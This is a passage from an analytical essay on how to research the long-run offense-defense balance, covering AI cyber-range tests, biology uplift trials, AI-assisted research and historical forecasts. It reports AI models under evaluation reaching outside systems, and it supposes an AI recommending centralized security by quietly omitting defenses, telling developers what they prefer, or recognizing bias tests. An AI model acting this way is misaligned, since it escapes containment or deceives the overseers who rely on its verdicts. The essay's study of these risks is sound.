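*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on the same networks with and without an AI defender that could strengthen machines, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when there was no defender and none against the best defensive arrangement. In a military intelligence exercise, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. In a business network, however, the attacker still compromised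 some machines, though the defender slowed it by a factor of three and cut the number compromised by 45 percent.

| Test | Active defender | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April (AISI) | No | Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 runs |
| The Last Ones, May (AISI) | No | A newer Mythos Preview took over in 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December (AISI) | No, automated protection only | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 |
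| Networks of 6 and 30 machines (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | Yes | Captured targets fell from 100 percent to zero |
| Business network (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | Yes | 45 percent fewer machines compromised |

The bottom two rows suggest that results from undefended ranges greatly overstate the attacker's chances against a competent defender, but they don't prove it. Some of the researchers work for a company that makes AI security agents and others for one that sells cyber ranges, so both groups have a commercial interest in defenders doing well. The attacks on the two smaller networks lasted only an hour, while a real intruder can wait for months. The defender in the most centralized arrangement also had full control of every machine, which few real security teams have.

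The quality of the defender matters too. A smaller model matched Opus 4.6 as a defender on some networks. On the business network it spotted the attacker ten times faster, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

A defender could stop every attack by shutting down the whole network, so a test has to count the damage the defense itself causes. *BlueSTAR* (2026) proposes a measure that includes this damage, how far the attacker gets, and which parts of the network matter most. The study tested a two-part AI defender on live networks. One part follows fixed rules when the signs of an attack are unmistakable, and the other reasons about ambiguous signs across several machines. The reasoning part contained attacks that fixed rules alone could not.

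Defenders can also test on systems much closer to the ones they use. In a two-week exercise, AISI had several models look for mistakes in the setup of a trial version of its research platform, then fixed the real problems they found. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* explains that such work is done because tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of how AI performs in real use.

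### Novices in a laboratory

The best-known biology test on a safe substitute is a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026. The 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks modeled on virus work, some with language models and the others with only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the work, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

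If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. With so few people, a standard 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with a language model to six points better, so AI might have nearly doubled the completion rate, had no effect, or lowered it. The trial is decent evidence that the models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

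The models also date from mid-2025, so the trial can't show what a novice could do with a model from late 2026. The cyber results are a reason not to assume that little has changed since then. The trial will remain useful as a baseline, because another team could repeat the same tasks with newer models and compare the results.

The trial's result also depends on whom it tested. When Wiblin interviewed the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange in January 2026, they discussed an S-shaped curve relating a person's expertise to their chance of success. On this curve, help makes little difference to people who would fail anyway or who can already do the work, and the most difference to people in between. Moulange said that most studies of novices had found little benefit, while evidence of a benefit was growing for people with PhDs. In Anthropic's own studies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely helped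 PhD-level biologists with weapons-relevant tasks, but Claude 4.5 Opus helped them enough to approach a limit the company had set in advance.

When about 94 percent of participants in both groups fail, most of them are probably on the flat lower part of that curve. A more sensitive test would recruit people nearer the middle, or measure how far each person got instead of whether they finished.

A written test gave a very different impression. The Virology Capabilities Test asks why an experiment went wrong, often with a photograph of the result. According to Moulange, the best AI models scored about 45 percent, while human virologists scored 22 percent in their own specialties. But a person may get excellent advice and still be unable to follow it, so success at diagnosing problems on paper is a poor substitute for a test of carrying out the work by hand.

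The low completion rate is only partly reassuring, because the danger depends on how many people try. If 1,000 determined novices attempted the work and 5 percent completed it, 50 would get past that step. They would still face the other steps of an attack, which the trial didn't test.

### From present tests to the mature balance

A successful red team shows that an attack is possible against the defenses it faced, but not that better defenses would fail. When a red team fails, we learn even less about the future, because a better attacker might succeed. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, it would have seen every attempt fail and might have concluded that ordinary hardening was enough.

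Sometimes an attacker needs only more computing power to do better. In AISI's paper on its first two ranges, performance rose by up to 59 percent when the models used 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) instead of 10 million, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. A red team that fails with a given amount of computing power therefore establishes a limit only for attackers who use no more than that.

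The number of attempts needed is another obstacle. To be 95 percent confident that a defense stops at least 99 percent of attacks, testers would need to see about 300 independent attempts all fail. For 99.999 percent, the share required when a million actors can attack, they would need about 300,000. Running the same model 300,000 times wouldn't be enough, because every run might miss the same opening. Direct testing therefore can't establish the very high success rates that matter for choosing a security architecture. Researchers have to estimate them from tests of separate layers, plus an argument that the layers fail for different reasons.

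These tests give only lower bounds on what attackers and defenders can do. Judging maturity also requires an upper bound, which has to come from physics or a proof.

Tests can still reveal a trend if both sides improve. On a given range, AI attackers might beat AI defenders in 60 percent of runs when both use a 2025 model, 40 percent when both use a 2026 model and 20 percent when both use a 2027 model. That decline would be evidence for the pattern in the software-flaw model, where heavy investment by both sides eventually favors defense. A steady rise would be evidence against it. Nobody could safely extrapolate either trend to maturity, but even its direction would be useful. To find it, testers would have to keep old networks, attackers and defenders so that they could run every combination, and avoid replacing a range as soon as a model solves it.

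### When the test is dangerous

During 2026, AI models under evaluation reached outside systems, including in the case described in AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. In October it resumed most of its work after tightening controls on internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

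These precautions can make a test less realistic. AISI originally allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, but ran Zero Energy with the internet off. An attacker who could look things up or download tools might have done better, so the safer test probably understates the threat. I think most people would accept that loss of accuracy, but the analyst has to allow for it.

Biology has a much older version of this problem. In 2011, two research groups announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. They wanted to know whether the virus could come to spread easily among people. Supporters argue that the same changes might arise in nature, and that knowing about them could help health agencies watch for them and prepare vaccines. Opponents reply that an accident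 could start the pandemic the research is meant to prevent, that publishing the results could help an attacker, and that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, when it introduced a review of individual projects.

The two sides' estimates of the risk also differ by a factor of more than a million. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic, or roughly 1 to 10 percent for ten laboratories working for ten years. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, replied that the research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ largely because Lipsitch and Inglesby started from past infections in high-security laboratories, while Fouchier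 factored in his own laboratory's particular precautions. His figure is so low that even a one in a million chance that the precautions didn't work as he believed could easily account for most of the total risk.

Researchers studying the mature balance have less reason to run these experiments than those preparing for next winter's flu. Making a new virus would show that one more attack is possible, which adds little if they already assume that a mature attacker could make almost any pathogen. They can also use harmless particles to test many of the filters and barriers that work against any virus. The case for making the pathogen is strongest when the defense is a specific vaccine or drug, but even then researchers may be able to study separate parts of the virus or a weakened version instead.

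### Dangerous answers

Working on a computer removes the risk of a laboratory leak, but the result may still be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. In 2022, drug discovery researchers showed that software designed to avoid toxic molecules could be used to propose them instead. They didn't make any of the molecules, but the list was still an information hazard, and the news that the method worked was a lesser one.

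The safest precaution is to ask for a bound instead of a design. A researcher can ask how small an infectious particle could be, and engineers can use the answer to choose a filter. Asking for a virus that gets through the filter might settle the same question, but it would also produce a weapon. However, a bound may be too loose to show which side of the threshold the balance is on, and a bound that favors offense is a clue for attackers. A public statement that no possible defense could stop a certain kind of attack might set people guessing, like the ban on nuclear physics in Bostrom's Szilard story.

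When researchers do need the details, they can restrict who sees them. Moulange favors "trusted tester" schemes that give people working on biological defense early access to powerful AI models, in some cases without the usual safeguards, and suggests using existing security clearances to choose these people. But the people who most need access are also among the most capable of misusing it. Moulange's example of a highly capable individual is Bruce Ivins, a leading anthrax expert at a US biodefense laboratory who allegedly carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, though nobody has shown this with complete certainty. Secrecy also means fewer people check the work.

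Staged disclosure tells the people who can fix a problem first and everyone else later. Irregular did this with the previously unknown flaws that GPT-6 Astra found, reporting them to the parties responsible and describing them publicly only in general terms. The method works when a repair is possible. If researchers found an attack with no defense, they could not report it to anyone able to fix it, and publishing it would never become safe.

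Restricted access and staged disclosure also distort the public evidence. Researchers can usually publish a finding that a defense works, but they may have to withhold a finding that an attack beats every defense they tried. The published studies could therefore suggest that defense is winning even if the complete results favored offense. Reviewers with access to the withheld studies could partly correct this by publishing only how many there were and which side they favored. Even that summary might leak something, but much less than the studies would.

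A stopping rule states in advance what will end the work, such as a failure of containment or an answer good enough for the decision. If a defense would have to stop 99 percent of attacks and tests already show that it stops at most 80 percent, finding a better attack adds danger without changing the choice. But the people applying the rule often want to continue, so it helps if someone outside the project can halt the work.

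Asking for bounds should come first among these precautions because it can avoid creating dangerous knowledge at all. The others try to control dangerous knowledge that already exists, and must keep working for as long as that knowledge is useful to an attacker.

### Searching for the black balls

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a much more ambitious search for the dangerous inventions that Bostrom compares to black balls in an urn. He wants researchers to map possible technologies as a tree, like the ones in strategy games, that shows which inventions depend on which others. They would mark the dangerous branches before anyone reached them, so that governments could steer research elsewhere instead of relying on surveillance after the danger appears.

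He argues that technology is easier to map than pure science or art because engineers develop it in steps, each building on something already established. The map wouldn't need every detail. A good mechanic can repair a car without memorizing the manufacturer's description of each part, by knowing what the main groups of parts do and which ones tend to fail. Existing methods of technology forecasting, such as patent analysis and expert surveys, could be a starting point.

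The most obvious objection to mapping the tree is that it is too big and its important branches too surprising. Ćirković answers that confident claims of impossibility have often been wrong, as when the philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars. He puts the burden of proof on the skeptic but concedes that such examples don't show the mapping problem is solvable. That concession seems right, and it matters more than he suggests, because a partial map could still be useful as a list of known dangers but can't show that the unmapped part is safe.

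A more troubling objection is that the search for dangerous technologies may help create them. To be sure a technology is a black ball, someone has to understand it well enough to know that it would work, that it would be cheap and that defenses would fail. That knowledge may be most of what an attacker needs. Anyone who read the finished map would also learn where to look, including people who would otherwise have spent years on harmless ideas.

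Keeping the map secret brings back the problem of insiders. The title of Ćirković's own paper refers to an awkward example, Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards kill her father. The military later recruits her to a secret base, and she uses its equipment to invite an alien invasion. Ćirković tells the story to argue that totalitarian rule creates people who want to destroy civilization. But Ye is also a brilliant specialist who was given access because the authorities needed her, and a secret map of dangerous technologies would require many people like that.

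Mapmakers could reduce the danger by keeping the map coarse, for example by marking anything that copies itself or releases a large store of energy, without designing any specific device. Scientists' warnings about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, suggest that people can sometimes recognize a danger at that level of detail. But a warning about all self-replicating systems would cover most of biology, including vaccine research, and governments would soon ignore it or ban much useful work. Narrowing the warning requires learning more about how the dangerous version works, so the mapmakers would have to decide how much they were willing to find out about each branch.

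## Using AI systems to do the research

Studying the mature balance in detail would take a huge amount of expert labor, since every attack channel needs its own limits, models and tests. AI systems could do some of this work, but knowing when to believe their results is much harder for some tasks than for others.

### Dividing the work

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has split AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one. An analyst could split research on the long-run offense-defense balance the same way. Six broad tasks are enough to show where AI might help.

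| Task | What AI could add | What could check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing attack channels | Searches across many fields for combinations that specialists miss | A safe test of some proposals, but nothing for the channels left out |
| Checking derivations | Recalculation of every figure, and proofs in a form a computer can read | Proof-checking software |
| Building models | Simulations run under millions of combinations of assumptions | Measurements, for the parts that have any |
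| Designing defenses | Cheaper filters, buildings and verified software | Building the defense and attacking it |
| Arguing opposing cases | The best available argument for each answer | A judge's opinion |
| Forecasting | Estimates of how many people will attack and how well institutions will maintain defenses | Events, if they happen soon enough |

Some of this help would take little effort. For example, the critique of the intergalactic argument called for a laser array at least a thousand times wider than its own formula implies, and a system that recalculated every figure would probably catch the error. But that system might never notice that a list omits something its writers had never seen, such as fire.

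Designing defenses also produces evidence about the mature offense-defense balance. If AI designed a sealed house at a tenth of Shulman's price, and tests confirmed that it worked, that would raise the minimum level of defense known to be achievable, even if nobody used the house. A new weapon would be evidence in favor of offense, but it would also be an information hazard.

### Proofs and software flaws

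The most striking recent results are in mathematics, and they are mainly relevant to checking derivations. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results that the company considered significant enough. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the manuscripts.

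About 42 percent of the main results in the AI mathematics papers OpenAI published have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Human readers have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

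Lean would have caught the sign error, but as with verified software, a correct proof is little use if the formal statement is wrong. Mathematicians also need to understand a proof before they can build on it. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. The startup Axiom has a better practice. It aims to publish a readable proof alongside each machine-checked one, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

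It is hard to tell from a list of successes how often a system fails. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, and Willison (2026) made a similar complaint about ten results from August, each of which reportedly cost less than $2,000 to find. An earlier test, in February, is more informative because OpenAI attempted all ten problems in a challenge called First Proof, so the total was known. At least five attempts were probably correct, but experts rejected one that the company had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. A researcher using such a system to check derivations would need to know about its confident mistakes as well as its successes.

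AI is also good at finding new attacks of a familiar type. In June 2026, 21 large organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Willison notes that Anthropic also spent $100,000 using the model to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and found some. This matters for the mature balance because encryption is a standard example of a defender's advantage, though a weakness in one method doesn't mean every method will fail. In both cases people had told the model what kind of thing to look for, so neither result shows that AI can discover an attack channel nobody has thought of.

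### Open-ended research

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not operate without people in any of the work Anthropic measured.

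Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the second model may well share that tendency. The 26 percent is also a share of work that doesn't reflect how important each task is, so someone who delegates a quarter of their tasks may still make every important decision.

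AI agents did worse in a direct test of harder research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the underlying model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

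The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which is most of what building a model of the offense-defense balance would require. They were much worse at interpreting the results. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent.

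Concluding that something is impossible after a few failed attempts would be an especially damaging mistake in research on the mature balance. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings and, when they failed, concluded that no such method existed. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". An agent would make the same mistake if it tried a few defenses against a pathogen and concluded from their failure that offense wins.

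The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Most of the runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed, although repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. The study is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do at the end of 2026, but stronger evidence that AI can be much better at engineering than at research judgment.

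METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI. But the estimate relies on benchmarks of tasks that are easy to verify. Anthropic staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, which METR considered very weak evidence.

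### Forecasts

Forecasting tournaments use questions about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best language model in its ForecastBench test scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081. Models have improved a lot since then, so the gap may well be smaller now.

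This record is relevant to inputs that can soon be checked, such as how quickly companies will install security updates next year. It is much weaker evidence about events decades away. The Brier score is also bad at distinguishing between very small probabilities. If an attack doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.001 percent scores practically zero. Tournament scores would hardly separate the two forecasters, but the choice between security architectures may depend on whether the probability is 1 percent or 0.001 percent.

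### A verdict with no answer key

Mathematicians can settle an argument about a formalized proof by running a proof checker, but no such checker exists for the claim that offense wins at technological maturity. The events that would settle that claim come after the security architecture has been chosen. Human experts aren't a reliable substitute for a checker. Kirgis and colleagues mention two experiments in which the organizers of a leading AI conference sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

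One option is to ask several models and see whether they agree. Suppose that either answer is equally likely beforehand and that each model is right 80 percent of the time. If five models reach the same answer independently, the probability that they are right is more than 99.9 percent (odds of 4^5 to 1). If they learned from the same material and always answer alike, the probability stays at 80 percent.

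Real models are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that all five take their answer from one shared source, which is right 80 percent of the time, and a 50 percent chance that they reason independently. The chance that all five are right is then

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8^5 ≈ 0.56

and the chance that all five are wrong is about 0.10. A unanimous verdict is therefore right about 85 percent of the time. Asking a hundred models would make things slightly worse. A hundred independent models would almost never be unanimous, so their agreement would nearly always come from the shared source, and the figure would fall back to 80 percent.

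Similarly trained models can share errors because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes train one model on the output of another. In early 1954, models that had learned physics from the available literature might all have wrongly assumed that lithium-7 would be inert in a hydrogen bomb. Giving the models different evidence would help more than adding more similar models. For instance, one could reason from physical limits while another gets only the results of safe tests.

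Disagreement between models is hard to interpret too. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that when a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's new results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". The older model may have found a real error, or it may have failed to follow a more capable model's proof. A Lean proof could settle the dispute.

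In adversarial debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Researchers hope that exposing a false claim is easier than finding the truth unaided. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debating models could read but the human judges couldn't. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who had no help. But the models could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. Models debating the long-run offense-defense balance would have no text to quote for the most important claims, and the judge might just pick the more persuasive side. Debate still seems useful for finding the weakest premise in a case, since the opposing side has good reason to attack it.

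A third option is to break the verdict into claims that people can check separately. Suppose it depends on 20 claims, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is only 36 percent, but it rises to 77 percent if proofs and experiments confirm 15 of them. The remaining five will probably be the hardest to check, such as the claim that no attack channel is missing, so 95 percent may be too generous for them. Even so, readers will know which five claims are unconfirmed, which they couldn't learn from the verdict alone.

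Researchers could also test a system on historical cases while withholding later knowledge. For example, they might give it everything known about nuclear physics just before Castle Bravo and see whether it questions the assumption about lithium. They would have to train a new model on text from before 1954, and there is much less of that. An existing model's knowledge of Castle Bravo could still influence its answer even if it were told to ignore it. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues avoid this problem by using unpublished findings, but these can't be used to test whether a system foresees events decades ahead.

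There are also few historical cases on which to test a system. If it judged 16 out of 20 correctly, a standard 95 percent interval for its true accuracy would run from about 56 to 94 percent. None of the 20 would concern a technologically mature civilization. A good score would justify some trust in the system's general judgment, while a bad one would be a strong reason not to rely on it.

Researchers have to test any AI judge on work it should accept as well as work it should reject. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agent's own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Anyone consulting several AI judges should decide beforehand how to combine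 their opinions, because otherwise they may favor the most convenient one.

### Who gains from the answer

AI developers are best able to run this research, and they have an interest in its outcome. A finding that offense wins would greatly strengthen the argument for restricting powerful AI to a few organizations, and a leading company might expect to be one of them. A developer that gives its models away has the opposite incentive, because a finding that defense wins would suggest that wide access is safe. Information Age points out that OpenAI's mathematical results could also benefit the company ahead of its planned stock market listing.

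Outside experts can correct some exaggerated claims quickly. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, replied that the model had only found existing solutions he didn't know about (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Bloom could refute the claim because the solutions were already in print. An exaggerated claim about weapons that don't exist yet would be much harder to refute.

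METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show both the value and the limits of outside review. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a company report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, it reviewed a later report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models it covered was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

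Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of that pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. Researchers who found that offense wins would also have a good reason to keep their evidence secret, and that secrecy would hide any mistakes they had made.

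Governments have a stake in the answer. A finding that offense wins would justify surveillance and emergency powers, and the country that expected to run a central authority would gain the most from it. A small country that expected to submit to that authority would prefer a finding that defense wins. Reviewers from both countries would be more credible than reviewers from only one, especially if they agreed.

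An AI system might also gain influence from centralized security, which on a world scale would probably depend on AI to watch people and decide what looks dangerous, as the software does in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. A system trying to gain influence would have a reason to recommend centralized security, and could do so without stating anything false by leaving out a promising defense. Even without such a goal, a system may learn to give the verdict its developer prefers if training rewards answers the developer likes.

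One partial test for bias in an AI system is to ask it the same physical question several times, changing who would run the central authority. How well a filter works doesn't depend on whether the model's developer or a rival would be in charge, so a change in the answer would reveal bias. A constant answer wouldn't rule out bias, because a capable system might recognize the test. Claims that anyone can check are safer, because a correct proof is correct no matter who gains from it.

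### Learning and commitment on the same clock

More capable AI could answer the question sooner, but it could also bring forward the weapons and the moment of commitment. A simple calculation shows when the research would still finish in time. Suppose that at today's pace the research would take *R* years, checking it and agreeing on what to do would take another *V* years, and commitment would come after *C* years. If AI speeds up the research and the approach of commitment by the same factor *k*, but leaves *V* unchanged, learning finishes first when

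*R*/*k* + *V* < *C*/*k*

which is the same as *k* < (*C* − *R*)/*V*. The table uses illustrative values of 20 years for the research, 5 for checking and agreement, and 30 until commitment.

| Speed-up from AI | Research | Checking and agreement | Commitment | Learning finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 5 years | after 30 years | 5 years early |
| 2 times | 10 years | 5 years | after 15 years | at the same moment |
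| 10 times | 2 years | 5 years | after 3 years | 4 years late |

In the bottom row, AI makes the research ten times faster, but the answer comes too late because the slow part of the work takes just as long. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar problem at Anthropic, where human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, raises a related worry that each new model would arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to verify that it is safe before it helps build the next.

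Optimists can reply that commitment may not speed up at all. If it depends on treaties, elections and construction, it might still come after 30 years, while a tenfold speed-up in research would produce the answer after 7. This is plausible for a central authority that governments set up by agreement. It is much less plausible if commitment happens because dangerous capabilities spread until nobody can recall them, since their spread requires no agreement. A government or company with a large lead in AI might also impose central control in less time than a treaty would take.

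AI could answer the question in time only if it became good at judging the long-run balance before it made catastrophic weapons cheap. The opposite order looks more likely for software. An exploit either works or fails, often within minutes, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and score each one automatically. They have no such way to score judgments about the long-run balance. Some defensive work, such as patches and formal proofs, is as easy to score as exploits, so developers could improve the odds by concentrating on that work and restricting access to models that are good at attacks.

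Someone would also have to do the research. Mint reported that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Anthropic notes that safety research often needs less computing power than training new models, so 6 percent may understate the effort. But most safety work has little to do with the long-run balance between attack and defense.

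Checking would have to speed up along with the research. In the bottom row of the table, checking and agreement must take less than one year instead of five. Machine-checked proofs and standard safe tests could save much of that time, but governments would still have to believe the answer and act on it.

Slowing AI development is the other way to win the race. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has published the text of a statement warning that the world lacks the technical and political tools to pace AI development deliberately. Anthropic has taken small steps on its own. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. It also wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, objects that outsiders can't confirm the training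 delay because they never saw the original schedule.

Suppose a new generation of models would arrive every six months, and a 90-day wait extends the interval to nine. A tenfold speed-up then becomes roughly 6.7-fold. The research takes 3 years and checking still takes 5, so the answer arrives after 8 years. Commitment comes after 4.5 years, which makes the answer 3.5 years late instead of 4. The gain is small because a general slowdown also delays the research. Keeping AI available for research on defenses while slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities would gain more, if the two could be separated.

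Research could also finish in time for some attack channels but not others. Engineers might need only a year to confirm that a filter stops every particle that could carry a virus, even if nobody yet knew whether other channels existed. A government could then build the filters before it had to choose an architecture.

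## How far past predictions justify trust

Nobody can check an estimate of the mature balance directly, so the closest available evidence is how well people have predicted similar things. Generals and politicians have forecast whether attackers or defenders would win the next war, and scientists have calculated whether something untried would cause a disaster. Both track records are relevant because estimating the mature balance requires working out from physics what weapons could do and forecasting how people would use and resist them.

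### What Europe expected in 1914

Before the First World War, most European general staffs planned to attack at once and expected to win quickly. Germany meant to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia. French doctrine relied on soldiers' morale to carry them through enemy fire. About 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22, 1914. By the end of the year, trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea, and they barely moved for more than three years.

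Much of this was knowable. Armies already had machine guns, quick-firing artillery and barbed wire. In 1898 the Polish banker Jan Bloch had argued that entrenched troops with modern rifles would be so hard to dislodge that a great war would become a long stalemate. European officers had also watched trench fighting in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, but they misinterpreted it. Japan won by attacking, and many observers concluded that determined troops could still overcome modern firepower, giving too little weight to Japan's terrible losses.

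Some commanders had private doubts. Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, had warned the Kaiser to expect a long and exhausting struggle, but Germany planned for a short one anyway. Bloch correctly predicted the stalemate but wrongly thought the cost would make a great war practically impossible, and governments fought one for four years. Even a correct estimate of the balance may not predict how people will respond to it.

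### The bomber and radar

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through." The only defense, he said, was to kill the enemy's civilians faster. His prediction was reasonable given the technology of the time. Bombers flew nearly as fast as fighters, which needed time to climb, and the best warning came from concrete mirrors that picked up engine noise a few minutes before the aircraft arrived.

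The solution came partly from a calculation about whether a radio beam could disable a pilot. The British Air Ministry put the question to the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt in early 1935. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that this would take far too much power, but also that an aircraft might reflect enough radio energy to reveal its position. Within weeks they had detected a bomber eight miles away. By 1940 coastal stations could spot high-flying aircraft about 100 miles out, and a network of observers, telephone lines and control rooms directed fighter pilots.

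Somebody could have made the same calculation in 1932, because Heinrich Hertz had shown in the 1880s that metal reflects radio waves, and a German inventor had patented a ship detector based on this in 1904. The prediction failed because it treated the warning time as fixed.

Radar explains only part of the error. In 1937 British officials expected a 60-day bombing campaign to kill 600,000 people, but German attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. The officials had extrapolated from casualties per ton of bombs in a few earlier raids, and overestimated how many casualties each bomb would cause.

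Baldwin's claim was also literally true, since some bombers always got through. Suppose a defense shoots down 10 percent of the bombers in each raid. Only 35 percent would survive ten raids, so the attacker couldn't keep up the raids for long. But 90 percent would reach their targets in the first raid, and with nuclear weapons one raid is enough. Those weapons made Baldwin's warning about cities right again in 1945, although air defenses had improved a lot since he gave it.

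### Tabarrok's case for stability

This history suggests that new technology can quickly upset the balance, but the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that large changes are rare. His main evidence is a graph of the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies a lot from year to year but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

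He makes a similar argument about cybersecurity. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, so a lone criminal now has more computing power than a large company had then. Yet viruses and ransomware still threaten only a small part of the online economy. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks.

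Tabarrok's explanation is that the two sides adjust until they reach a new equilibrium. Attackers also have to defend themselves, since an invader must hold the land it takes and a hacker must secure their own computers. A technology that helps only with attack may therefore change the balance of power less than it seems. Defenders also respond to new threats. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any protection that cost less than its carriers are worth.

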